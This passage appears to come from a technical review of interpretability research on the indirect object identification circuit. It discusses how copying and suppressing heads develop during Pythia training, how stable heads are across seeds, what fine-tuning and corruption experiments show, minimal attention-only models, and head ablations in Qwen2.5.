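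Results from editing the text itself agree with this. When Dahiya and Blondin put a third name at S2, Pythia-160M's accuracy at the floor rose from 30.9% to 50.4%, almost exactly chance. In the nine PolyPythia models, the logit difference after the edit averages about 0.05. The residual stream experiment shows that the model's state at S2 carries the information that matters, both early and late. But the change of sign follows from the change in behaviour, so it isn't separate evidence of a new mechanism.

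Random vectors at other positions shifted the logit difference in the same direction early and late. At S1 they raised it by about 2.1 at both stages, and at the IO they lowered it by 3.5 at the floor and 9.1 at the end. These directions are expected, because destroying a mention of a name should usually lower that name's logit. At S1+1, the control position, they lowered the logit difference by 0.8 at the floor and 4.5 at the end.

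*Detection Without Suppression* (2026), an earlier version of the work that Dahiya and Blondin presented at an ICML workshop, reports almost the same effects at S2 (+0.94 and −4.13), but an effect of exactly 0.000 at its control position. If they patched from the matched prompt at a position before S2, the effect there had to be zero, for the same reason that path patching with swapped names misses previous token heads. In that case, the random vectors in the later version are a better control.

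The workshop version also gives an accuracy of 41% during the dip, compared with 31.7% in the later paper. A different set of prompts or a different checkpoint could explain the gap. Accuracy is below chance in both versions.

### Heads that copy the repeated name

To find the components behind the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn at the floor. They kept a head if replacing it raised the probability of the correct name and improved that name's logit relative to both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. This selected 21 of 144 heads in Pythia-160M, 17 of 384 in 410M, 22 of 128 in 1B and 12 of 144 in the retrained 160M model. They fixed these lists before testing the heads on new prompts.

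In the first test, they replaced each selected head's output at END with a control mean, the head's average output over separate prompts without a repeated name. An output from a single prompt could help just by promoting whichever name was in that prompt, but an average over many names shouldn't favour any of them much.

| Model | Change in logit difference with the control mean | Change in the repeated name's logit after a swap at S1 | Change in the substituted name's logit after a swap at S1 |
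|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| Pythia-1B | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |
| Retrained 160M | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |

In the official 160M model, the improvement is about as large as the entire wrong preference. In 410M, it is only about 40% as large, so other components probably contribute there. (These comparisons are rough because the tests used different prompts.)

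The choice of heads mattered a lot in the official 160M model. Dahiya and Blondin built 200 other sets of heads from the same layers, with similar attention patterns and outputs. None of these sets improved the logit difference by more than 0.056, while the selected set improved it by 1.092 on the same prompts. In the retrained model, the best of the 200 sets improved it by 0.316, almost as much as the selected set's 0.319, so the evidence that these particular heads are special is much weaker for that model.

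The second test, shown in the last two columns, is better evidence of copying. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values that the selected heads read at S1 with values from a prompt that had the other name in that position. In all four models, the original name's logit fell and the substituted name's logit rose. The heads therefore carry the name's identity from S1 to END, which a copy score alone can't show.

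The test doesn't show that the heads treat repeated names in a special way. Dahiya and Blondin looked for such an effect by comparing the logit of a name when it appears at S1, at S2, at both or at neither:

*I* = *z*(both) − *z*(S1 only) − *z*(S2 only) + *z*(neither)

*I* is zero when the effects of a name's two mentions simply add. For example, a name's logit might be 0 when it appears at neither position, 2 when it is only at S1, 1.5 when it is only at S2 and 3.5 when it is at both. A mechanism that gave matching names an extra boost would make *I* positive. The measured values were all negative, from −0.335 in 1B to −1.250 in the retrained model, so two mentions add less than the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this if heads divide a limited amount of attention between the mentions.

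So the harmful heads could just be early name movers that aren't yet directed to the correct name. The published circuit for the fully trained Pythia-160M partly supports this. Haklay and colleagues list 14 heads in it, and five of the 21 harmful heads are among them, compared with about two expected by chance. The five are name movers 8.2 and 10.7, induction heads 4.6 and 4.11, and S-inhibition head 6.6.

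Tigges et al. saw head 4.6 become a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, but its effect on the answer at that stage was unclear. Dahiya and Blondin list it among the five heads that most promote the repeated name at the floor, which is at 4.2 billion tokens. The head therefore seems to have made the model worse at the task when it became a name mover.

Dahiya and Blondin also found that the selected heads in the official 160M model, as a group, stop being harmful and eventually help. One would expect this if the heads kept copying names but the model learned to direct them better. Still, 16 of the 21 heads aren't in the published final circuit, so heads that later become name movers can't be the whole explanation.

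### A suppressing head that forms later

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for a head that helps the fully trained model by lowering the repeated name's logit. They replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts and chose the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. The chosen heads were 8.9 (L8H9) in Pythia-160M, 12.12 in 410M and 11.0 in 1B. All three attend from END to S2 and lower the repeated name's logit.

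Haklay and colleagues list head 8.9 in their published Pythia-160M circuit as a copy suppression head that lowers the repeated name. Two analyses that chose heads in different ways therefore give the same account of what it does. Replacing it reduces the final logit difference by 70%, from 3.790 to 1.131. Head 8.9 is the most helpful head by this kind of measure, and like its counterpart in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, it suppresses the wrong name instead of promoting the right one.

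Dahiya and Blondin then followed 8.9 back through training:

| Step | Tokens seen | Attention from END to S2 | Output in the direction of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 4.2 billion | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 93.4% | −6.220 |

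The example sentence has 14 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give S2 about 7%. At the floor, head 8.9 gives S2 much less. One checkpoint later, the head attends mostly to S2, but its output is still fairly weak and takes longer to develop. The head in 410M follows a similar path, with attention to S2 rising from 6% to 72% between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The 1B measurements cover only the floor and the end.

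The timing fits the idea that the early model copies names before it can suppress the wrong one. But the lack of a suppressing head can't fully explain why accuracy is below chance. With head 8.9 disabled, the fully trained 160M model still picks the right name on 77.7% of prompts, and the 1B model without its suppressing head does so on 99.3%. Other changes after the lowest-accuracy checkpoint are therefore enough to raise accuracy above 50%, unless the remaining heads compensate for the suppressing head only when it is disabled.

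The S-inhibition heads are the obvious candidates for explaining the recovery, since they would direct the copying heads away from the repeated name. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that these heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers, but have little measurable effect during the dip. That figure may include head 8.9, which also attends from END to S2. The later paper concentrates on the single suppressing head. Measuring how heads 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 affect the name movers between steps 1,000 and 5,000 would show how much of the recovery comes from the S-inhibition heads guiding the name movers better.

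The retrained 160M model shows the order in more detail. Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to its 12 copying heads and to a separate set of 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, and the suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6,000, more than 3,000 steps after the floor. If the model's accuracy passes one half well before step 6,000, something other than the suppressing heads must have started the recovery.

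### Transplanting the mature head

To test whether suppression could improve the early model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's weights at the floor checkpoint with its weights from the final checkpoint. They copied the head's query, key, value and output matrices and its own biases, and left the rest of the early model unchanged. The head then computed new outputs from the early model's activations.

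In Pythia-160M, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. The share of the gap between the early and the final model that this closes is

(0.849 − (−0.753)) ÷ (3.790 − (−0.753)) = 1.602 ÷ 4.543 = 35%

| Model | Head | At the floor | After the transplant | Final model | Gap closed | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | −0.753 | +0.849 | 3.790 | 35% | 68.7% |
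| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | −0.702 | +1.876 | 3.093 | 68% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | −0.543 | +0.984 | 3.226 | 40% | 81.0% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together had much less effect, closing 11% of the gap in the 410M model and 6% in the 1B model, and making the 160M model slightly worse. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 didn't work either, and moved the 160M logit difference only to −0.535. The early head therefore has yet to learn the mature head's function, rather than already performing it weakly.

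In the 410M model, Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the eight heads that do most to promote the correct name. Transplanting these together with the suppressing head closed 88% of the gap.

The transplant is the best evidence that the suppressing head could have contributed to the recovery, because it changes the early model's behaviour in the predicted direction. It doesn't show how much the head contributed during training, because it puts a fully trained head into a partly trained network, whereas in training the head and the rest of the network changed together.

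It is also unclear how the transplanted head finds the right name to suppress. The early model's activations must already contain something it can use, possibly a signal at S2 that the name has occurred before. But copy suppression heads attend to words that the model is already about to predict, and at the floor the model favours "John" over "Mary". The head could therefore suppress "John" without any information about repetition. Comparing its attention to S1, S2 and the IO after the transplant would help separate these explanations, since a signal at S2 would make the head attend more to S2 than to S1.

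The second explanation would also suggest why copying comes first, since a head that suppresses predicted names has little effect until other heads start predicting them. Dahiya and Blondin raise a similar possibility but note that the training data could instead explain the order. One could test this by preventing the copying heads from forming during training and checking whether head 8.9 still learns to suppress names.

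### Information that is present but has little effect

*Detection Without Suppression* proposes that the early model can tell that a name is repeated but doesn't act on it. Its main evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. During the dip, a probe at S2 in Pythia-160M could tell repeated names from others with 99% accuracy. But a probe on the same model with random weights already reached about 89%, so most of the probe's success doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

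In a more useful test, from the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin found the direction in the activations that separates repeated from non-repeated names, and subtracted it at S2. Accuracy at the floor fell steadily, from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting, though it should have risen if this information were misleading the early model. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The early model therefore seems to use the signal already, to some extent, in favour of the right name. This counts against the simplest version of "detection without suppression", in which the signal has no effect.

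Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a similar delay on other tasks. He tested six Pythia models from 160M to 12B at eight checkpoints, on four kinds of artificial prompts that did not include IOI. Probes could read the relevant information almost perfectly from step 1,000. But when he pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the effect on the answer was within the range for random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others it moved the answer the wrong way, and in one it helped.

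All four harmful cases were at step 1,000 or 2,000, the same steps at which the three main models did worst on IOI. This is intriguing but weak evidence of a connection, because the tasks are different and about two of the 48 results would pass Xun's cutoff by chance. His first checkpoint is also step 1,000, so the results don't show how well a probe would do before training, which mattered a great deal for IOI. A replication on two OLMo 2 models gave the same pattern, but Xun rates it as weak.

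A model could use the information even if steering clearly failed, because the direction that best separates two sets of activations may not be the one that later heads use. Xun's results are a good reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence of a working circuit, but they reveal little about which parts of the IOI circuit are in place at each step.

### Larger Pythia models, GPT-2 and OLMo

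Dahiya and Blondin also looked for the early preference in larger Pythia models, in two GPT-2 small models that researchers at Stanford had trained independently, and in the open model OLMo-1B. The interventions vary, so effect sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Model | Early preference | What they replaced | Change early in training | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Logit difference −0.504 | The name at S2 in the text | +0.456 | −4.076 |
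| Pythia-6.9B | Accuracy 32.3% | The residual stream at S2 | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia-12B | Accuracy 42.0% | The residual stream at S2 | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| GPT-2, first run | Logit difference −1.475 | The first MLP's output | +1.123 | −4.081 |
| GPT-2, second run | Logit difference −1.741 | The first MLP's output | +1.472 | −4.607 |
| OLMo-1B | Logit difference −0.220 | The residual stream at S2 | +0.045 | −5.137 |

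All six models prefer the repeated name early in training, so the dip is not specific to Pythia's architecture or training text. This early preference is the most important result here because the change of sign would follow from it.

OLMo is the least clear case. Its early accuracy is 43.7%, and replacing the residual stream at S2 removes only about a fifth of its preference for the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced layers 4 to 7, which may not cover all the relevant information. They also tested just two OLMo checkpoints, which is enough to show that this preference exists early in training but not when it starts or ends.

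The suppressing head in each GPT-2 run, 10.10 in one and 10.7 in the other, was chosen as in Pythia, by its effect in the finished model. Replacing either head changed the logit difference by only about −0.002 at step 1,500. At the end of training, replacing 10.10 lowered it by 1.928 and replacing 10.7 lowered it by 1.506. But this method finds the most helpful head, which could equally be a name mover or an S-inhibition head without data on its attention pattern or its effect on each name. The results show that an important head becomes useful late in both runs, but they don't confirm that it is a suppressing head.

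Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name also improved the floor in five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B, by between 0.149 and 1.808. Dahiya and Blondin take this as evidence that early information about repetition is harmful. In Pythia, however, the first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention heads, so its output depends only on the token at its own position and can't include information about whether the name has occurred before. Replacing that output at S2 changes part of the model's representation of the name there, which would make it harder for later heads to match the name with S1. In GPT-2, the first MLP comes after the first heads, so its output could include information about repetition.

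Xun found that one public version of Pythia-2.8B has checkpoints with different step labels but identical weights, which is a problem for anyone trying to repeat the work on this model. He cites a user's report that the files are the same from step 0 to about step 6,300, which would cover the entire dip. Comparing the weights of neighbouring checkpoints is a quick way to detect the duplicates.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested a factual recall task in which a more recently mentioned entity competes with the correct one. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then recovered to 91.7%. They found no such reversal on subject-verb agreement. Early failures of this kind are therefore not specific to IOI, but they don't happen on every task.

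Dahiya and Blondin describe a recurring pattern in training, in which information that hurts early on becomes useful later. They do not conclude that all these models share a circuit, because they ran the main tests for copying, with the control mean and the swapped values at S1, only on Pythia-160M, 410M, 1B and the retrained 160M model. In the other models, each intervention tests only part of the explanation, and none shows how individual heads are connected. Their caution is reasonable, because two models could both favour the repeated name early on, having learned to copy before learning which name to copy, and still solve the task differently after training.

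## Changing the training: new seeds, fine-tuning and small models trained on the task

Retraining a model from another random seed is the most direct way to test whether its circuit is an accident of one training run. The new seed changes the starting weights, and often the order of the training text, while the architecture and training recipe stay the same. If the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small were such an accident, retrained models would solve the task with other kinds of heads.

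Researchers have also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, which tests how easily further training changes its existing circuit. They have trained tiny models on only a simplified version of the task, which tests how much of the circuit is needed for the task.

### Attention patterns across seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations to measure how similar attention heads are from one seed to the next. Twenty-four of the configurations had two, four or eight layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer and with or without MLPs. The team trained 50 copies of each on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with five copies of each trained on 9 billion tokens. Half of the configurations used the optimizer Adam, and half used AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly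 at every step.

Head numbers mean nothing across seeds, so Bali and colleagues matched heads by where they attend:

1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention matrix, which has one row for each token and shows how that token's attention is divided among the tokens up to it.
2. Turn each matrix into one long vector and take the cosine similarity of the two heads' vectors. For attention, this runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). Average it over the prompts.
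3. For each head in one model, keep the similarity of its best match in the same layer of the other model.
4. Average this best-match similarity over all the retrained copies.

In symbols, the stability of head *h* is

*S*(*h*) = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ *s*(*h*, *j*ₙ)

where *N* is the number of copies, *j*ₙ is a head in the same layer of copy *n*, and *s* is the average similarity from step 2.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Stability also dipped in the middle layers of other configurations, and the dip was larger in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. GPT-2 small's induction and S-inhibition heads fall in that range, and its name movers come just after it.

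Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers often matched heads one or two layers away.

The measure may cause part of the dip. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers are the least similar to other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will have a close match in another model. A score of 1.0 in the first layer could therefore mean either that the same distinct heads formed again or that the layer has few distinct heads. Subtracting a head's average similarity to all the candidates from its best-match score would help separate these explanations.

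Training with AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, but the strength of this relationship varied a lot between configurations.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few can attend to only a few positions, which guarantees some agreement on short prompts.

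The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This would make sense if different sets of heads supplied similar information to later layers. But Bali and colleagues compared residual streams using centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotations of the vectors, and compared heads using a different measure, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale.

They conclude that the universality of heads is a matter of degree, and warn that circuits described in a single model may be "stochastic artifacts". The warning is reasonable for claims about individual heads. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, though these correlations were small and noisy. However, the study did not test IOI or any other circuit. Most of its models probably had no IOI circuit, since they were trained on only 2 billion tokens, about the point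 at which name movers start to appear in Pythia.

### Why a role can recur without a matching head

A head's role in IOI depends on a small part of its attention matrix. The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so the matrix has 14 rows, and a name mover's role depends on the last one.

Suppose two heads attend only to the first token from every position except END. From END, one attends to "Mary" and the other to "John". Their attention patterns match in 13 of 14 rows, so their similarity is 0.93, although one would copy the right name and the other the wrong one.

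Suppose that both heads attend to "Mary" from END, but at the other positions one attends to the first token and the other to the current token. Both heads could be name movers, but their similarity is 2/14, or 0.14, because only the first and last rows agree.

Attention patterns also leave out what a head writes, so they can't tell a name mover from a negative name mover.

Heads with several functions are even harder to match. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads by their weights alone. It classified all three of GPT-2 small's name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them, but each of the five also implemented many other relations. Another training run could combine name copying with different functions, producing a head that would attend differently on ordinary text. The same method classified all the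 mover heads in GPT-2 medium as copying names, so this role can recur in a model where no single head corresponds to GPT-2 small's head 9.9.

A model can also divide a role differently among its heads. In GPT-2 small, four heads share the S-inhibition role. If one head did all of that work in a retrained model, at most one of the four could have a close counterpart that did the same share.

### How many heads carry the answer

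To find out whether roles recur, researchers have to intervene on the retrained models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that the right answers are opposite. They ran one prompt, replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at END with those heads' outputs on the other prompt, and let later heads recompute. The swap succeeds if the model prefers the other prompt's answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose swap succeeds on more than 90% of pairs.

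| Model | Runs | Smallest set of heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, from OpenAI | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained at Stanford | 5 | 2 in every run |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 1 in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, and 5 in one |

The set of five heads is the smallest that a search found. A smaller set could exist, but it would need at least three heads. The other sizes are exact minimums.

These numbers are much smaller than 26 because the swap is meant to find a bottleneck, not the whole circuit. It acts only at END, so it can't include the heads that detect the repetition at S2. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are all S-inhibition heads. Replacing their outputs sends the opposite signal to the name movers, which He and colleagues did not change, and the name movers then copy the other name. This is as expected from the original circuit, and the method did not favour S-inhibition heads over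 name movers. No swap of just two of the model's 144 heads succeeded on more than 47% of prompts.

In each of the five Stanford models, exactly one pair of heads, out of 10,296 possible pairs, carries the answer. OpenAI's model has three such heads instead of two, but the difference may not come from the seed. The Stanford team also used a different copy of the training text and scaled down attention scores more in later layers.

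The Pythia runs are a better test because they share a training recipe. All ten runs chose the right name on 91% to 99% of prompts, but the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run and 23.6% in another. The choice of a 90% threshold can't explain a gap this large.

Some of the variation between seeds may arise because results fluctuate during training and runs stop at different points in those fluctuations. After step 20,000 of the official Pythia-160M run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest set changed twelve times. One of the Stanford models was much steadier, with its best pair succeeding on 94% to 96% of prompts throughout the second half of training.

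The 29% is hard to reconcile with the effect of head 8.9, the suppressing head in Pythia-160M. In *Copying Before Suppression*, replacing this head's output with its average removed 70% of the final logit difference. Swapping in the output from the opposite prompt should remove about twice as much, enough to reverse the answer on most prompts. The different prompts and He and colleagues' use of 16-bit precision might explain the conflict. Other heads might also compensate more for a reversed signal than for a missing one. Applying both interventions to 8.9 on the same prompts would settle this.

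A successful swap does not show whether a head in the set directs the name movers, copies the name itself or suppresses the wrong name, because any of these would count as carrying the answer. Two runs with different set sizes could still use the same algorithm, with one spreading the work over more heads.

Other features of training are more consistent across runs than these counts. The nine extra Pythia-160M runs all went through the early preference for the repeated name, and Trott found that previous token heads appear at similar steps across seeds. Together with the bottleneck at END, this makes it unlikely that the general approach is an accident of one run, although the number of heads involved does depend on the run. No one seems to have traced the full circuit by path patching in several seeds, which would be needed to support a claim about how the heads are connected.

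### Fine-tuning on correct sentences

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small for up to 100 epochs on 6,360 complete IOI sentences built from the original 15 templates. At several points during training, they traced the circuit again by hand, using path patching and the original role tests.

| Epochs | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, new circuit | Gap between the new circuit and the original heads |
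|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

To get the last column, Chhabra and colleagues ran only the original circuit's heads inside the fine-tuned model and compared the result with the new circuit's. They treat the gap as the contribution of newly recruited heads. The gap was 2.20 out of 11.50 after three epochs and 0.41 out of 26.65 after 100 epochs. By this measure, heads already in the original circuit produced most of the improvement after three epochs and nearly all of it after 100.

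The improvement is less impressive than it looks because GPT-2 small already preferred the right name on almost every prompt. Training can keep increasing the difference between the two logits even after a model gets every answer right. The useful result is where the extra logit difference comes from.

Name mover 9.9 attended less to the repeated name, and its output favoured the correct name more strongly. The direct contribution of head 10.10, a backup name mover, rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three epochs. Chhabra and colleagues describe this as a change of role, but 10.10 already behaved much like a name mover in the original model, so it may only have grown stronger.

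They also copied each head's attention pattern from the fine-tuned model into the original one. Copying the patterns of the circuit's heads improved the original model's performance, so fine-tuning improved where these heads attend as well as how strongly they write to the residual stream.

The negative name movers also grew stronger, even after long training, although they lower the logit of the right answer. Chhabra and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Copy suppression could be a simple explanation. Fine-tuning makes the earlier layers predict "Mary" much more strongly, which gives these heads more to suppress, so their own weights may hardly have changed. Putting the original weights of head 11.10 into the fine-tuned model would test this.

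The circuit also persisted after further training on other material. Chhabra and colleagues examined versions of GPT-2 small that others had fine-tuned on instructions, mathematics papers and Wikipedia text. These models had logit differences of 3.46 to 5.39, and the circuits found in them kept 97% to 100% of the full model's performance.

### Fine-tuning on wrong sentences, and recovery

Chhabra and colleagues then tried to damage the circuit. They made three corrupted versions of the data, each with one name changed. For a sentence that ends "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca", where Mark is the repeated name, the changes were:

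| Corrupted ending | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" (a random name) | Name movers stop copying the right name |
| "Mark gave flowers to Mark" (the repeated name) | Logit difference falls from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs |
| "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" (no repeated name) | No significant change |

Training on random final names made the model give different names nearly equal probabilities. After three epochs, on a prompt about John and Mary, "Mary" had a logit of 21.70 and "Elizabeth", which is not in the prompt, had 21.40, making "Mary" only 1.35 times as likely. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered the name movers away from both names in the prompt.

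Training on the repeated name reversed the circuit instead. Head 9.9 now raised the logit of the repeated name and lowered that of the correct name. Knocking out the S-inhibition heads no longer had much effect.

The negative name mover 11.10 also reversed and began to lower the repeated name. Chhabra and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the two kinds of head are intertwined. Copy suppression again predicts the result without any change in the head's rule, because a head that lowers predicted words will lower "Mark" once 9.9 promotes it.

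They next retrained both damaged models on correct sentences, using three epochs for the model damaged with random names and five for the one damaged with repeated names. Both performance and the heads' roles recovered. Head 9.9 again copied the right name, more strongly than before the damage. The recovered circuits resembled the original and had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%.

The return of the same heads in this experiment is much weaker evidence of universality than finding them in a new seed would be. The damaging fine-tuning ran for only a few thousand steps at a low learning rate, so the weights probably stayed close to the originals, and the easiest way for retraining to restore the circuit was probably to reverse those changes. This shows that brief fine-tuning doesn't erase the circuit, but not that a model without it would build it again. A harder test would be to give the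 four S-inhibition heads new random weights before retraining, then check whether the same heads or different ones take over the role.

### The smallest model that solves a symbolic version

A model trained from scratch on the task alone starts without an existing circuit. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained several such models, without MLPs or normalisation, on sequences containing only a start marker, three names and an end marker. At the end marker, the model predicts the name that occurs once. The answer is "Mary" after "John Mary John" and "John" after "John Mary Mary".

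There are only six names, which gives 60 possible sequences. The residual stream has eight dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | All six names about equally likely |
| 1 | 1 | About 50% for each of the two names in the sequence |
| 1 | 2 | Always right |
| 2 | 1 | Also solves the task |

The second and third models have the same number of parameters, because Adhikari gave each head half the width when there were two.

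One head isn't enough, probably because a head uses the same weights to turn a name into an output wherever the name occurs. If attending to the first mention of "John" raises that name's score, attending to the second raises it too, so the head can't add a name at one position and subtract it at another.

A one-layer model can't solve the task by attending mostly to the name that occurs once. The query at the end marker is always the same, and the key at each name depends only on that name and its position. The ratio of attention between the first two names therefore can't depend on the third, even though only the third determines which of them is the answer.

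### The two-head solution on one example

With two heads, the model can add and subtract. Adhikari found that one head is additive: it attends to the first two names and raises both. The other is contrastive: its output points towards the correct name and away from the incorrect one. For "John Mary John", with invented numbers, the logits might be:

| | Mary | John | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
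| Additive head | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Contrastive head | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Mary" is then *e*⁶ ÷ (*e*⁶ + 5), or 99%. For "John Mary Mary", the additive head's output stays the same while the contrastive head's signs switch, so the model predicts "John". In the actual trained model, the contrastive head also raises both names somewhat.

How the contrastive head gets its signs right is less clear. Adhikari reports that it attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. This can't be quite right for individual sequences, because the ratio of attention between the first two names is fixed. But the attention maps are averages over all names, and an average could show this pattern if some names attract more attention than others. A name that attracts a lot of attention gets a larger share when it occurs once than its first mention gets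 when the name is repeated.

A simpler solution gives the same totals. Suppose the additive head raises each of the first two names by 6, and the contrastive head attends only to the third name and lowers it by 6. "Mary" ends at 6 and "John" at 0, and neither head has to detect which name is repeated. One of Adhikari's experiments supports this reading, because the contrastive head attended mainly to the third position when he gave every name the same averaged embedding. A model trained without position information reached only about 70% accuracy, so position was also important for performance.

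The two-layer model works differently because its later head can use the earlier head's output. Adhikari tested this by subtracting that output from one input of the later head at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and 27% for the key. Judging by these drops, the connection runs mainly through the query and the value, although the paper's abstract describes it as mainly "query-key".

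The query connection is the closest thing in these models to the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Why the task does not force the GPT-2 small circuit

Heads in the same layer can't affect each other, so the one-layer model can't have S-inhibition heads, a chain from previous token heads to induction heads, or duplicate token heads that pass a signal to later heads. It also works without backup heads or MLPs. It still copies the names and lowers the logit of the repeated one.

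The contrastive head resembles the suppressing heads in larger models (head 8.9 in Pythia-160M and head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium), but the rest of the circuit is absent.

Choosing the name that occurs once therefore doesn't require GPT-2 small's circuit. If separately trained language models keep forming S-inhibition heads that direct name movers, something besides the task must help explain why, such as the variety of ordinary text, the architecture or the way training proceeds. Recurrence across models is thus more informative than it would be if this circuit were the only possible solution.

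The symbolic task is far easier than the original. The names always occupy the same three positions, whereas in real sentences their positions vary. Adhikari also trained on all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a pair of names it had never seen. He doesn't report repeating the experiment with other seeds, so the heads might not split into an additive and a contrastive one in every run.

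But a version of the two-head solution would also work on the standard IOI sentences. One head could copy every name in the text, while another lowered the logit of the most recent name. In the standard templates that name is always S2, so the model would answer correctly without detecting a repetition.

On ordinary text this shortcut would often make predictions worse, because stories frequently mention the same person again. Training on such text would therefore favor suppressing names more selectively, which training only on IOI does not. Adhikari similarly suggests that large models' circuits may be more complex because the models have to handle many tasks at once. He trained each of his models on only one task, so his experiments don't test this. An experiment could test it by mixing increasing amounts of ordinary text into the training data and checking when heads that steer other heads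 first appear.

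## The task in other languages, model families and architectures

Nearly everything known about the IOI circuit comes from GPT-2 and Pythia. Recent open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen learn from far more text, and their attention heads share some of their parameters. Mamba, another type of language model, has no attention heads. Researchers have tested the task in all of these models, but most measured only which components matter and not what they do, which takes much more work to find out.

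### Disabling one head in Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Every Pythia head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, has 14 query heads in each layer and two sets of keys and values, each shared by seven heads.

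Venkatesh disabled each head on 20 IOI sentences and measured how far the logit difference fell. Venkatesh then disabled heads one after another on 500 sentences, in greedy order, until the logit difference had fallen by 80%. If only a few heads have to be disabled to reach that point, the task depends on few heads.

| Model | Logit difference | Fall without the top head | Layer of the top head | Heads disabled for an 80% fall |
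|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. But the ablation counts are not really comparable because, as Venkatesh notes, disabling a shared key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it. One ablation in Qwen2.5 may therefore disrupt six or seven query heads, more than the two to five heads that must be ablated in Pythia.

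The top head in the two larger Qwen models is in layer 0, which is also suspicious. A head in layer 0 has no earlier heads to take input from, so it can't be a name mover that S-inhibition heads direct. It could detect repeated names, as heads 0.1 and 0.10 do in GPT-2 small. But disabling attention in layer 0 also cut these models' accuracy on simple factual questions by more than 90%, so the damage probably isn't specific to IOI. Venkatesh's control, a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule out more general damage. Disabling the same layer 0 head on ordinary text would be a better control.

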